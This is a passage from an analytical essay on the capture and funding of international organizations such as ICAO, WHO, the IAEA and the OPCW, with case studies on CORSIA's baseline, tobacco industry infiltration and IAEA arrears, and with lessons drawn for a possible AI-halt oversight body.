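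The autonomy index relies on what the heads of organizations say about their own power. It also measures only freedom from states, so it counts money from companies and foundations as a sign of autonomy. An organization that became independent of its member states by depending on an industry would score well.

When governments can't easily monitor an organization's work, its officials have room to slack as well as to do good work. Lall agrees with his opponents that such work weakens governments' control, and disagrees only about the consequences. His conclusion assumes that officials are, on average, closer to the organization's goals than governments are. That assumption is plausible for food aid, where hungry people and charities on the ground will notice if deliveries stop. It is less safe for an inspectorate, because years of careless inspection can look exactly like years of compliance.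 The donor ratings would not show whether the assumption holds there, since they measure general effectiveness and are a poor guide to rare, disastrous failures.

The sample is also a limit, because more than three quarters of the original 53 organizations work in development, education, the environment, humanitarian aid or health, and neither the IAEA nor ICAO appears in the data. In a review essay on the book, Edward Mansfield asks why governments and others so often keep supporting organizations that perform badly. That support is hard for Lall to explain, because he expects poor results to drive supporters away. Mansfield also points out that organizations that perform well can have harmful side effects that nobody anticipated.

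### WHO as a captured organization

Lall compares WHO with UNAIDS (the UN's program on HIV and AIDS), the vaccine alliance Gavi, and the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria. He finds that, over time, autonomy and performance both fell at WHO and UNAIDS and both rose at Gavi and the Global Fund. In the donor ratings up to 2018, Gavi ranks 3rd, the Global Fund 10th, UNAIDS 25th and WHO 43rd.

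Lall sees the American decision to suspend WHO funding in April 2020, at the height of the COVID-19 pandemic, as a dramatic example of a common practice. The United States gave notice of withdrawal in July, and President Biden reversed both steps in early 2021, but by then WHO had lost money and credibility that it badly needed during the pandemic.

Heldt and colleagues, by contrast, counted WHO as a case of slack but not FAO, which is next to WHO in Lall's ranking, in 44th place. Evidently an organization can perform badly whether or not it escapes its members' control. Governments had no means of stopping WHO's quick response to SARS. That response supports Lall in one respect, but it fits poorly with an account of steady decline.

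The comparison with Gavi and the Global Fund also suggests that institutional design matters somewhat. Lall says that formal design alone cannot explain why they did better. But both bodies bring drug manufacturers, campaign groups and others together with governments, and Lall notes that partnerships often give such groups seats on the board, which dilutes the power of states to set the agenda or block decisions. Those seats are a formal rule that apparently holds in practice, though they may also give an industry influence over the body.

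### Stone's account of informal governance

The World Bank ranks first in Lall's book, although the United States has enough votes to block its major decisions. Scholars have also found that the Bank lends more and pays out faster to countries aligned with Washington. An organization can therefore yield to a great power and still be well regarded by donors. Randall Stone, a political scientist who has studied the International Monetary Fund (IMF) in depth, offers an explanation of how both can be true.

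*The Limits of Expertise in International Organizations* (Malis, Rosendorff and Smith, 2026) summarizes Stone's view that international organizations have two parallel sets of rules: formal rules that embody consensus among the members, and informal rules that give powerful states exceptional access. In ordinary times, a powerful state follows the formal rules even when it dislikes a result, and in return the other members tolerate its taking control when its important interests are at stake. The weaker states accept this because they still benefit most of the time. The powerful state holds back because an organization is useful to it only if others join willingly, and if it had to force them, it might as well act alone.

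Studies of the IMF have found that countries politically important to the United States get loans with fewer and looser conditions. Malis and colleagues also cite Zimbabwe, which opposed an American-sponsored resolution on Iraq in the UN Security Council in 1992 but changed its position when threatened with new conditions on its IMF loans.

Lall rejects Stone's idea of an orderly bargain, in which states break the rules rarely and on matters of high importance, and other states mostly expect it. Lall finds that interference is common, hard to predict and bitterly contested. The evidence seems to differ by organization. At FAO, government delegates dominate almost every stage of policymaking, and there is little sign that a great power intervenes only in rare, important cases. The IMF looks much more like Stone's description.

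If great powers intervene only when the stakes are high, as Stone argues, an organization's long record of fair treatment is weak evidence of how it will behave in a crisis. A halt body might inspect minor laboratories impartially for ten years and still give in to a great power the first time it found a violation at that power's leading company, or when that power wanted to resume development.

### A secretariat that shades its advice

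The great power may not need to intervene, because the staff may anticipate what it wants. *A Political Economy of International Organizations*, an earlier version of the same work by Malis, Rosendorff and Smith, shows how this can happen even if the staff have no political sympathies.

The model describes an organization that funds projects, such as the World Bank. One dominant state holds a share α of the votes, less than half, and many smaller members hold the rest. Each project has a public value, which the smaller members care about, and a political value to the dominant state. (In the 2026 version, the dominant state and the smaller members can each care about both values.) The dominant state announces whether it supports a project. The staff estimate the project's public value and decide whether to put it forward. If they do, they disclose their estimate before the vote. The staff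 gain when members approve a project and lose time and credibility when members reject one.

A project needs half of all votes, and the dominant state holds a share α of them. If the dominant state is in favor, the project needs a share x of the smaller members' votes such that α + (1 − α)x = 1/2, so x = (1 − 2α)/(2 − 2α). If the dominant state is opposed, the smaller members must supply the whole half, so (1 − α)x = 1/2 and x = 1/(2 − 2α).

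| Dominant state's share of the votes | Share of other votes needed with its support | Share needed without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 16% | 40% | 60% |
| 30% | 29% | 71% |
| 45% | 9% | 91% |

The United States holds about 16 percent of the votes at the World Bank. In a model by Malis and colleagues, the staff can risk proposing a mediocre project when they have those votes, but hold back a fairly good one when they don't. The paper calls this shading. The staff give their honest estimate of every project they propose, and the bias is entirely in which projects they choose, so a member who checked every report for accuracy would find nothing wrong.

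The more expert the staff are, the less they shade their recommendations toward the dominant state. If they could measure public value perfectly, the smaller members would ignore their own guesses and all vote the same way, and the dominant state's minority of votes would stop mattering. The staff would then recommend whatever was worth its cost to the smaller members. Some expertise also benefits the dominant state, because better-informed staff propose more projects, including ones it likes. But if the staff are too expert, the dominant state gets so little for its money that it may prefer to leave. The smaller members will leave if the dominant state's share of the votes approaches half and the staff stop caring about public value. Malis and colleagues conclude that an organization that needs both the dominant state and the smaller members can have too much expertise as well as too little.

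The smaller members can gain by giving the dominant state more votes, up to a point, because staff who expect defeat propose very little. The founding of the IMF roughly fits this pattern. The United States put up about 60 percent of the money but took only about 30 percent of the votes, and its chief negotiator, Harry Dexter White, doubted that many countries would join a fund that one or two powers controlled. But the IMF case illustrates the argument without testing it, and the researchers chose the numbers in their examples to match the history.

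Where each state has one vote, a great power's own vote gives it little influence over the staff. If all 35 members of the IAEA's Board vote, a simple majority is 18. The staff need 17 of the other 34 votes if a great power supports them and 18 if it doesn't. A great power that wants the IAEA, WHO or ICAO to slant its advice therefore needs other means, such as its allies' votes, withheld dues, the removal of an organization's head or a threat to leave. Officials who dislike losing will still hesitate to bring forward a finding that a powerful member has said it will fight.

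### A defect or the price of participation

Lall sees great-power influence as a defect because it lets a powerful state use a common project for its own ends and provokes other states into doing the same. Stone, like Malis and colleagues, sees it more as a concession by the other members, because a great power that got nothing extra would act alone and withdraw its funding.

Recent American policy partly supports both sides. The second Trump administration has withdrawn from or cut its support for multiple international organizations (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2026). Malis and colleagues attribute earlier withdrawals of this kind to expert secretariats no longer serving a dominant state. But Carnegie attributes the recent ones to the administration's outlook, which is more transactional and more protective of national sovereignty than its predecessors'. The organizations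 presumably did not become much more expert or less obliging between one president and the next. If a great power will stay in exchange for influence, an election can suddenly raise the amount it requires, so no fixed amount will guarantee that it stays.

Whether it is worth accepting a powerful state's influence also depends on what the organization does. When the IMF goes easy on an American ally, it may waste money, but its other loans can still do some good. An inspectorate that went easy on a great power would remove the main reason that power's rivals had for accepting inspection. In the earlier example, each of the other states lost 1 unit from an exemption, but if the exempt laboratory belonged to a leading AI power, they could lose the whole value of the agreement. Members of a halt body could therefore offer a great power influence over budgets or appointments much more safely than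 influence over findings. The IAEA already gives leading nuclear states similar influence through near-permanent seats on its Board, and one proposal for AI would go further, with a council built around the United States and China.

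## The case that the main danger is capture by the regulated industry

An organization can be independent of every government and still serve the companies it is supposed to restrain. Airlines, drug makers and nuclear utilities have no vote at ICAO, WHO or the IAEA, but they have more at stake in the decisions than almost anyone else, and they often know more about the subject than the governments that vote.

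### How an industry gains a hold

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account in 1971, arguing that industries generally acquire regulation and that it then works mainly for their benefit. He never used the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. His explanation rests partly on an idea that ProMarket (2021) says he took from another economist, Mancur Olson: a compact group of producers can organize much more easily than a scattered public. For example, S&P Global's *Airlines could save $15 billion from new emissions baseline* (2020) reports a figure from the airlines' trade association for the savings from a single change to a climate rule. If everybody on Earth had shared an equal loss, each person would have lost less than $2, so the airlines had much more reason to lobby for the change than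 any member of the public had to oppose it.

Regulators also depend on the industry for information. Engine makers know how much fuel their next engines will burn, and drug companies hold the trial results for their own drugs. A company can influence a decision by choosing which information to share. Leading AI developers would have the same advantage over a body overseeing an AI halt.

Experts are also scarce, and someone who understands reactors has usually learned about them at a company that builds or runs them, and may hope to go back. In Japan, officials who had overseen nuclear power often retired into jobs at power companies, a practice known as *amakudari*, or "descent from heaven". Even without a bribe, an official who deals with the same engineers every week may come to see problems as they do, which the legal scholar James Kwak calls cultural capture.

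The charter itself can help the industry. If it requires the organization to promote an activity, as ICAO's and the IAEA's do, staff will tend to see a decline in that activity as a failure.

### A test for capture

It is harder to show that any of this has happened in a given case than critics tend to assume. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define capture as the process by which an industry, through its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Anyone who alleges it should therefore do three things:

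- say what the public interest was, in terms that somebody else could dispute
- show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry
- show that the industry acted on purpose to bring this about, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of the move

Proving capture takes more than showing that an industry had a motive or came out ahead, since a rule that serves the public may also suit a company. One of Carpenter and Moss's examples of thin evidence is a letter Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, wrote to a railroad president in 1892. Olney advised him not to seek the repeal of the law behind the new railroad commission, because the railroads could make the commission useful to them. The letter shows only that Olney, who had an interest in the matter, expected the railroads to capture the commission, but scholars have quoted it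 ever since as proof that they did.

Carpenter and Moss leave open how to measure the public interest. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests judging it by the aims that legislators wrote into the statute. An international organization's nearest equivalent to a statute is its charter or a resolution that all its members adopted.

Capture can also be weak, leaving the public still better off with the regulation than without it, or strong enough to cancel that benefit. Stigler worried mostly about companies that use rules to keep competitors out. Carpenter and Moss think that recent complaints are more often about "corrosive" capture, in which companies weaken rules or their enforcement. Corrosive capture matters most for a safety body.

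The test is demanding, and Carpenter and Moss accept that it may miss real cases. It would miss a regulator who had absorbed the industry's outlook without anyone trying to persuade him.

### ICAO's environmental committee and the carbon dioxide standard

ICAO's environmental rules begin in its Committee on Aviation Environmental Protection, whose members are experts that states nominate. Trade associations for airlines, airports and manufacturers take part as observers, as does a single coalition of environmental groups. The committee meets in private and keeps most of its working papers confidential.

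The observers do a good deal of the work. To show its support for ICAO's carbon offsetting scheme, the International Air Transport Association (IATA), which represents the airlines, told ICAO's Assembly that the industry had devoted "substantial time and resources" to the committee's working groups and technical analysis for the scheme (IATA 2022). This help may have been innocent, and ICAO would struggle without it. But outsiders can't compare what the industry asked for in those groups with what the groups produced, so they can seldom prove the third part of the test or rule it out.

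The committee agreed on a carbon dioxide standard for aircraft in February 2016, and the Council adopted it the next year. The standard limits the fuel an aircraft may burn in cruise flight. It has applied to new designs since 2020, and from 2028 manufacturers will have to stop building older designs that exceed the limit. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group that belongs to the environmental coalition, calculated that the standard would require new aircraft in 2028 to burn, on average, about 4 percent less fuel than those delivered in 2015. Fuel is one of an airline's biggest bills, so manufacturers were likely to achieve that much anyway. When the US Environmental Protection Agency adopted the same limits in January 2021, it projected that they would not reduce emissions.

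There is good evidence that ICAO's first standard was weak, but only circumstantial evidence that the industry made it weak. A standard that changes almost nothing could well come from a captured committee, but it could also come from ICAO's ordinary method, which is to set limits that existing technology can meet at a reasonable cost, mainly to stop the worst performers from getting worse. For large new designs, the committee chose a level near the strict end of the options it had modeled, though all the options assumed technology that was already close to market. In 2025 it agreed on a stricter limit for new designs from 2031.

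### The change to CORSIA's baseline

The argument over ICAO's offsetting scheme was much more public. The Assembly adopted the Carbon Offsetting and Reduction Scheme for International Aviation (CORSIA) in 2016. It requires airlines to buy credits to cover any growth in emissions from international flights above a baseline. Each credit represents a tonne of carbon dioxide that a project elsewhere has avoided or removed. States could choose whether to join the pilot phase (2021 to 2023) and the first phase (2024 to 2026), but most must take part from 2027.

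ICAO works out each airline's bill in two steps. It first calculates a growth factor for the whole sector:

growth factor = (this year's emissions − baseline) / this year's emissions

Each airline then multiplies its own emissions by that factor. If the sector's emissions are below the baseline, the factor is zero and no airline owes anything, so the scheme's effect depends on where the baseline is set.

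The Assembly had set the baseline at the average of emissions in 2019 and 2020. Then the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet. In March 2020 IATA asked ICAO's Council to use 2019 alone, and IBAC, the business aviation council, wrote in support. IATA's *COVID-19 and CORSIA* (2020) set out the case in May. Emissions in 2020 might drop to 250 million tonnes, a level last seen some 25 years earlier, which would make the baseline about 30 percent stricter than intended. IATA added that states might reconsider volunteering if the cost rose that much.

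The Council agreed on 30 June, but only for the pilot phase. ICAO (2020) explained that the old baseline would have made airlines offset more even though they were flying less, which the members had not intended in 2016. The Council also invoked the safeguard in the Assembly's resolution against an "inappropriate economic burden" on the industry. ICAO's *Draft* (2020) of the decision cited forecasts that airlines would lose up to $400 billion in revenue that year.

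Schneider and Graichen (2020), in *Should CORSIA be changed due to the COVID-19 crisis?*, modeled a fast and a slow recovery for the Oeko-Institut, a German research institute, and warned that a 2019 baseline would remove every obligation in the pilot phase in both cases. Using that baseline until 2035 would cut total obligations by somewhat more than a quarter in the fast recovery and about three quarters in the slow one. Their prediction for the pilot phase was correct. According to ICAO's *CORSIA Newsletter December 2024* (2024), the growth factor was zero in all three years, and in 2023 the covered routes emitted about 330 million tonnes against a baseline of about 351 million.

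We can estimate what the airlines avoided. Transport & Environment's *Assumptions and methodology adopted in CORSIA related analysis ahead of ICAO Assembly* (2022) put average emissions for 2019 and 2020 at 71.9 percent of the 2019 level. Applying that percentage to the covered routes gives a baseline of about 252 million tonnes for 2023, so airlines would have owed credits for roughly 78 million tonnes that year. A special option in the pilot phase might have reduced that amount. They would probably have owed little for 2021 and 2022, when traffic was still low. The table repeats the calculation for three possible baselines.

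| Baseline | Owed for 2023 (million tonnes) | Owed for 2024 (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 2019 and 2020, the original rule | 78 | 103 |
| 85% of 2019, the rule since 2024 | 32 | 56 |
| 100% of 2019, the rule for 2021–23 | 0 | 2 |

The Assembly returned to the question in 2022. IATA asked it to keep 100 percent of 2019 emissions as the baseline until 2035, while environmental groups wanted the original average back. The Council proposed 85 percent as a compromise. GreenAir News, a trade publication, reported that IATA switched to supporting this during the Assembly, and the members adopted it. If IATA had got its first choice, airlines would have owed about 2 million tonnes for 2024 instead of 56 million.

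According to ICAO, China proposed another revision of the baseline at the 2025 Assembly, but it is still 85 percent. Airlines then got their first bills, for 2024. The growth factor for that year was about 0.154, GreenAir News reported, so an airline that emitted a million tonnes on covered routes must buy credits for about 154,000 tonnes. IATA most recently estimated that airlines will need credits for between 169.5 and 214.8 million tonnes over the whole first phase (reprinted in Thome 2026, *CORSIA*), and they have until January 2028 to settle. For 2024 to 2035, ICAO estimates a total of between 950 million and 1.5 billion tonnes (*Technical Assessments in Support of the 2025 CORSIA Periodic Review*).

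Whether the 2020 change was capture depends first on what CORSIA was for. IATA said the purpose was to hold net emissions at around 600 million tonnes, the level forecast for 2020. If so, the Council only stopped an unusual year from tightening the rule, and policy did not move away from the public interest. Schneider and Graichen judged the scheme by how much mitigation it would produce. They calculated that lower traffic would roughly cancel out the lower baseline, so under the old rule airlines would have had to offset about as much as expected before the pandemic, or less. By that measure, the change was unnecessary and benefited the airlines.

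The industry's part is easier to establish. IATA asked openly, and about three months later the Council gave it much of what it wanted. Gordon-Harper, writing for a sustainable development institute, describes the decision as a response to IATA's request. But governments also had their own reasons. S&P Global reported that the European Union's 27 members backed a 2019 baseline on 9 June, arguing that it would keep the scheme's ambition about the same. Many governments were also spending heavily to keep their airlines in business, and might have made the change without a request from IATA. The opponents had interests too. *Open letter by carbon market stakeholders* (2020), which Carbon Market Watch published, came partly from people with a stake in selling credits.

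The industry very probably influenced the 2020 decision, but it is hard to call ICAO captured on this evidence. Carpenter and Moss require a consistent or repeated pattern before they call an agency captured, and two years later the members rejected the industry's first choice, at considerable expense to the airlines.

The stronger argument for capture concerns the scheme as a whole. By its own account, the industry campaigned for a single global measure, and in 2022 IATA asked the Assembly to rule out separate carbon prices on the same flights. A cheap global rule helps airlines if it keeps away expensive regional ones. GreenAir News quotes an estimate by Transport & Environment, a European campaign group, that offsetting would add €1.70 to the price of a ticket from Europe to the United States. The European Union is considering extending its own carbon market to flights of up to 5,000 km,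 and IATA wants it to rely on CORSIA instead (Orient Aviation's *IATA marks the 10th anniversary of CORSIA* (2026)). This is close to Stigler's description of an industry that wants to be regulated on its own terms. But it shows that the industry has a motive and benefits more clearly than it shows that the industry controls the regulator. The same is true of ICAO's decision in October 2026 to join an IATA alliance that aims to increase the supply of credits (IATA's *ICAO Joins Supporting Alliance for CORSIA EEU Supply* (2026)), because a regulator may reasonably want airlines to be able to comply.

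### Tobacco companies at WHO

Several industries would like WHO to keep quiet about their products. In 1999 Director-General Gro Harlem Brundtland asked four outside experts, led by the Swiss health official Thomas Zeltner, to find out what tobacco companies had been doing to the organization. Lawsuits in the United States had forced the companies to release millions of internal documents, so the experts could read the companies' own plans.

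Their July 2000 report described a campaign over many years to subvert WHO's work on tobacco. Companies hired supposedly independent consultants and hid the payments. They used an association of tobacco growers to lobby developing countries, and tried to turn other UN agencies against WHO's program. An American lawyer sat on an advisory committee of WHO's regional office for the Americas while taking money from British American Tobacco.

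WHO's cancer research agency was another target. It was running a large European study of lung cancer in people who lived or worked with smokers. Elisa Ong and Stanton Glantz, who went through the company files for *The Lancet* in 2000, found that the study cost about $2 million over ten years and that Philip Morris planned to spend as much in one year to counter it. The study estimated that living with a smoker raised the risk of lung cancer by 16 percent, but it was too small to rule out chance, and in 1998 a British newspaper told its readers that passive smoking did not cause cancer.

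The tobacco companies' intent and actions are about as well documented as they could be, but a resulting shift in WHO's policy is much harder to find. The companies infiltrated WHO and probably slowed it down without ever getting control of it. Zeltner's group thought it reasonable to believe that the campaign had done significant harm, though they could not quantify it. WHO did not become any friendlier to tobacco. Its cancer agency published the study and in 2002 classed second-hand smoke as a cause of cancer, and in 2003 WHO's members adopted a tobacco treaty that requires governments to protect their health policies from the industry.

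### Drug makers and the 2009 pandemic

In the dispute over swine flu, critics instead began with a policy that suited an industry and inferred that the industry had arranged it. WHO declared H1N1 influenza a pandemic in June 2009, which activated vaccine contracts that some governments had signed in advance. The disease then proved much milder than many had feared, and governments ended up with large stocks of vaccine they did not need.

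A year later, Deborah Cohen and Philip Carter reported in the medical journal *BMJ* that three scientists who had helped write WHO's 2004 guidance on pandemic vaccines and antiviral drugs had also received money from Roche or GlaxoSmithKline, which made such products. WHO had not disclosed these payments in the guidance. It was also keeping secret the names of the committee members who had advised the Director-General on the emergency, so nobody outside WHO could check them for similar ties.

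An independent review committee led by the American physician Harvey Fineberg reported in May 2011 that it had found no evidence of malfeasance, and no evidence that commercial interests had influenced or tried to influence WHO's decisions. But it criticized WHO for keeping the names secret and for handling conflicts of interest poorly.

The finding deserves weight, because the critics had shown that advisers had ties to companies but not that the ties changed the advice. However, Fineberg's committee had nothing like the tobacco files. If a similar committee had investigated WHO's tobacco work in 1990 using WHO's own records and some interviews, it would probably have found very little.

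The companies may also have influenced WHO without any misconduct by its advisers. Roche had not released the full reports of its trials of Tamiflu, the main antiviral that governments stockpiled, so even an honest adviser in 2004 would have relied on what the company had chosen to publish. Researchers with the Cochrane network, which reviews medical evidence, obtained the full reports only in 2013. They concluded the next year that the drug shortened symptoms in adults by about 17 hours and found no good evidence that it kept people out of hospital, although its value in severe cases is still disputed.

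In May 2016, WHO's members adopted broader rules, the Framework of Engagement with Non-State Actors. WHO may not deal with the tobacco or arms industries, and it may not borrow staff from companies. It must refuse a company's money for a project if the company has a direct commercial interest in the result. A nonprofit that is not at arm's length from business counts as a business, a rule that would have covered the tobacco growers' association. But the framework does not cover individual advisers, who declare their interests under separate rules. It also leaves foundations and many companies free to earmark their gifts, and it would not have made Roche release its trial reports.

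### The IAEA's duty to promote nuclear energy

The IAEA has a statutory mandate to "accelerate and enlarge" the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity. It also writes safety standards for reactors and runs safeguards. Many governments avoid combining promotion and oversight at home. The United States abolished its Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 largely because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, negotiated at the IAEA in 1994, requires its parties to separate the two jobs effectively. The IAEA itself does not separate them in the same way, though it is not an ordinary regulator, because it cannot give orders to power plants.

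Critics raised this concern again after March 2011, when a tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors at Fukushima in Japan. Some complained that the IAEA was slow and mostly passed on what the Japanese government told it. Iouli Andreev, a Russian scientist who had worked on the Chernobyl cleanup, told Reuters that the agency was too close to the nuclear industry to do its job properly.

The IAEA's earlier work in Japan lends some support to the criticism. In 2007 it sent a team to review Japan's nuclear safety regulator, which was part of the ministry responsible for promoting nuclear power. The team asked Japan to clarify the regulator's role but broadly praised the legal framework. In 2012 an investigative commission of Japan's parliament blamed the Fukushima accident on collusion among the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, and said in effect that the industry had captured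 its regulator. The IAEA team had reviewed an unusually clear case of capture and treated it mainly as an administrative problem.

Yukiya Amano, then the Director General, replied that the IAEA was not a "nuclear safety watchdog". Each state was responsible for safety, and the agency depended on Japan for information. This accurately described the agency's powers, but it did not explain the mild review of 2007. The agency was much harsher in its 2015 report on the accident. It blamed a widespread assumption in Japan that the country's plants were so safe that such an accident was unthinkable, and it criticized how the country had organized regulation.

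None of this evidence passes Carpenter and Moss's test. The mandate gives the agency a reason to be gentle, and the 2007 review was gentle, but nobody has shown that companies acted to make it gentle. Reviewers also have a reason to be gentle whatever their charter requires them to promote, because they need an invitation from the government they are reviewing.

The concern is weaker still for safeguards. A utility gains nothing when a government diverts plutonium to a bomb, and would suffer if the scandal turned the public against nuclear power. Promotion also helps inspectors, because many states accepted safeguards as part of a bargain that promised them help with nuclear technology, and an organization that only inspected would have had less to offer them.

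After Fukushima, the secretariat asked for more power over the industry. In June 2011 Amano proposed that international teams check one in ten of the world's reactors, chosen at random, over three years. Member states instead adopted a plan that kept such reviews voluntary. Some of those governments may have been protecting their own nuclear companies. If so, the industry got its way through its governments and didn't need to capture the agency.

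## Does whoever pays an organization control it?

The governments that wanted to keep the IAEA's safety reviews voluntary had enough support to do so. A government that lacks the votes may still be able to use its money as influence, because a few members pay most of the budget at the IAEA, WHO and ICAO. In 2026 the United States, the largest of those contributors, was behind on its dues to several international organizations.

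A payer has four levers:

- late payment, in which the money arrives months after it falls due and the payer demands nothing
- withholding, in which the payer refuses to pay until it gets something, or to punish a decision it dislikes
- earmarking, in which the payer gives extra money but restricts its use
- exit, in which the payer leaves and stops paying altogether

Financial pressure can change what an organization decides, or only what it can afford to do. Suppose a government stops paying an inspectorate. If the inspectors then leave an awkward finding out of their report, the government has gained control over a decision. If they report everything they find but visit half as many sites, the government has only weakened them. A government with something to hide may be happy with either result, but the two need different remedies.

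### The 1982 walkout and the zero-growth budgets

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor in Iraq. At the IAEA's General Conference in September 1982, members voted 41 to 39 to reject the credentials of Israel's delegation. The American delegation walked out. The United States, which paid about a quarter of the agency's budget, suspended its participation and held back its contribution. It returned in February 1983, after Hans Blix, the Director General, confirmed that Israel was still a member with full rights. Israel took its seat at the next conference.

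Pressure from a payer seems to have worked here, but on a narrow question. The vote on credentials applied only to a session that was about to end, so the United States obtained an assurance about the future more than a reversal. The dispute was also about who could attend, not what inspectors reported. And we can't separate the effect of the money from the effect of the agency possibly losing its most important member.

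The big payers achieved much more by voting together. John Carlson and John Tilemann, a former chief of staff to two IAEA heads, describe how in *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources* (The Korea Times). Since the 1960s the major Western contributors have consulted in an informal body called the Geneva Group. In the 1980s the group began insisting on "zero real growth", which let budgets across the UN system rise only with inflation. It later moved to "zero nominal growth", which did not let them rise at all. If prices rise 3 percent a year, an agency on zero nominal growth loses about a quarter of its purchasing power in ten years.

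A dozen governments on the IAEA's Board can block a larger budget without breaking any rule. In 2003 members relaxed the budget limit to give safeguards more money, but that exception also followed the priorities of a large payer, the United States, which supported it.

Meanwhile the agency had more members and harder inspections, in Iraq and then in Iran. It covered the shortfall with voluntary contributions. The United States has long made large ones, and China now contributes too. Carlson and Tilemann warn that this money can give donors disproportionate influence over the agency's priorities. The Board formally controls gifts to the IAEA, but governments that held down the common budget could still pay for the programs they thought vital. The members as a whole therefore lost some control over the agency's work to a few donor governments, although none of this shows that a donor altered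 a safeguards finding.

### How long the money lasts

The IAEA has also come close to running out of cash. In September 2023 its Director General, Rafael Grossi, told the Board that members owed more than €200 million and that in a month he would be unable to pay salaries, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA to run out of money within weeks, Grossi warns*. About 44 percent of members were in arrears, including the major donors. Grossi could name only one precedent, a shortage in 1995 that he said had led to a "very complicated situation".

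Grossi thanked the American ambassador for letting the agency use some money "in a creative way" to get through the month. The United States had presumably restricted that money to another purpose. If so, one donor's permission helped keep the agency open, which gives that donor potential leverage over it. But Grossi complained about salaries and lighting, and did not mention any government that wanted something in return.

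The next shortage built up over at least a year. In November 2025 the agency reported a serious lack of cash, and the *EU Statement at the IAEA Board of Governors on Any Other Business* (2025) noted that all EU members had paid in full. By May 2026 members owed €124.2 million, nearly a third of a year's dues, according to the *EU Statement on Agenda item 2* (2026). Yet the agency had used 99.8 percent of its regular budget in 2025, slightly more than in 2024. The unpaid dues must have made planning difficult, but by that measure they had not yet reduced the agency's work.

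In June 2026 Grossi warned that the IAEA could cover its operations only until mid-August. More than half of the members had not paid, including some with the largest bills, according to the European Union's *EU Statement Any other business Financial situation of the IAEA* (2026). Carlson and Tilemann wrote that the United States and China together accounted for 45 percent of the budget and that both increasingly paid late.

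A simple calculation shows why two late payers can have this effect. Suppose an agency spends the same amount every month, the payers of 45 percent of its dues send nothing, and everyone else pays in full in January. The money from the others covers 55 percent of the year, or 6.6 months. If the agency also has one month's spending in reserve, it lasts 7.6 months, which takes it to about 19 August. More generally, where s is the unpaid share and r is the reserve in months:

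months of operation = 12 × (1 − s) + r

| Share of dues unpaid | Months with no reserve | With one month's reserve | With three months' reserve | Reserve needed to last the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.8 | 11.8 | full year | 1.2 months |
| 22% | 9.4 | 10.4 | full year | 2.6 months |
| 25% | 9.0 | 10.0 | full year | 3.0 months |
| 45% | 6.6 | 7.6 | 9.6 | 5.4 months |

The example matches Grossi's date partly by luck. Many smaller members had not paid by June either, and the IAEA's actual reserve, the Working Capital Fund, has for years held only about €15 million, roughly two weeks' spending. With a reserve that small, the money in the example would run out around the start of August. Some of the missing 45 percent had probably arrived, or the agency had other cash to draw on. It could also have spent more slowly. Cutting spending by a tenth from January would make 7.6 months' money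 last 8.4 months.

The table also shows how much harm routine late payment does. Since the early 1980s the United States has usually paid its dues for a calendar year out of the budget for the fiscal year that begins that October. If it owes 25 percent and everyone else pays in January, an agency with no reserve can operate until the end of September, just as the American money arrives. But if a second large payer is equally late and the two together owe 45 percent, the agency needs a reserve of 2.4 months' spending to reach October. The IAEA could therefore cope with one large late payer much more easily than with two.

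Refusing to pay is worse than paying late because the agency can spend its reserve only once. In the example, if the same members also refuse to pay the next year, the agency will start that year with no reserve and run out of money in mid-July.

The IAEA did not close in August 2026. On 9 September its Board reported Iran to the UN Security Council, the first such referral of Iran in 20 years (Murphy, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). In November the agency was still sending members confidential findings on Iran (CNA, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). Evidently enough money came in or the agency slowed its spending, but we can't tell from either event who paid. Carlson and Tilemann still described an ongoing crisis in September.

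The IAEA stopped all its field inspections in Iran in February because of the war, not for lack of money (IAEA 2026). It made one routine visit, to the Bushehr power station, around the start of June. By then it had been unable for almost a year to verify 440 kg of highly enriched uranium, and even a fully funded agency could not have verified it without access.

### The chemical weapons inspectors

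A funding shortage at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) did more visible damage. The OPCW inspects chemical plants and oversees the destruction of chemical weapons under a 1993 treaty. In November 2026 it was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, according to *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026). Its new head, Sabrina Dallafior, told staff that the largest contributor had not paid its dues in full and that operations would pause in December.

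The pause threatened work that the United States had reason to want. In May, OPCW experts had confirmed the discovery of dozens of chemical weapons left over from the Assad government in Syria, and in August they began supervising their destruction. Just over half had been destroyed by late September. These details come from a letter to the US Secretary of State by the biosecurity scholar Greg Koblenz and 18 other experts, reprinted in *Time To Fund the OPCW* (Erath, 2026). According to the letter, the United States owed $17 million in unpaid dues, and the OPCW's financial advisers had warned in July that the organization might have to start canceling inspections by mid-August.

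The United States owed most of the missing money, and other members owed the rest. The United States had paid about 20 percent of its dues for the year by October, according to Prime's *США выплатили 20% от положенных взносов в ОЗХО, пишет WP* (2026), a Russian summary of Washington Post reporting. Depending on whether the $17 million was its whole bill or the unpaid part, it owed roughly €12 million to €16 million of the €21 million or so that was missing.

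So the arrears reduced what the OPCW could do. There is no sign that they changed a finding, or that the United States wanted them to. It had voted for the budget it then failed to fund. Erath notes that the organization has long had support from both American parties, and thinks it was affected by a general skepticism about international bodies. In 2002, by contrast, the United States said what it wanted when it secured the removal of the OPCW's head.

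ICAO has had less trouble, though the United States pays about a fifth of its dues. ICAO sets each state's share mostly by capacity to pay and partly by how much civil aviation the state has, so the countries with most at stake in safe flights pay more. The best-known dispute over its American dues concerned management and did not involve any aircraft standard. US law requires the State Department to withhold 15 percent of US dues from UN agencies that fail to publish audits or protect whistleblowers. The United States pressed ICAO on whistleblowers in 2019, after reports that ICAO staff had mishandled a cyberattack, and the Council revised its ethics rules the next year. The pressure may have helped, but the reports had embarrassed ICAO anyway.

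### WHO's donors, and the American exit

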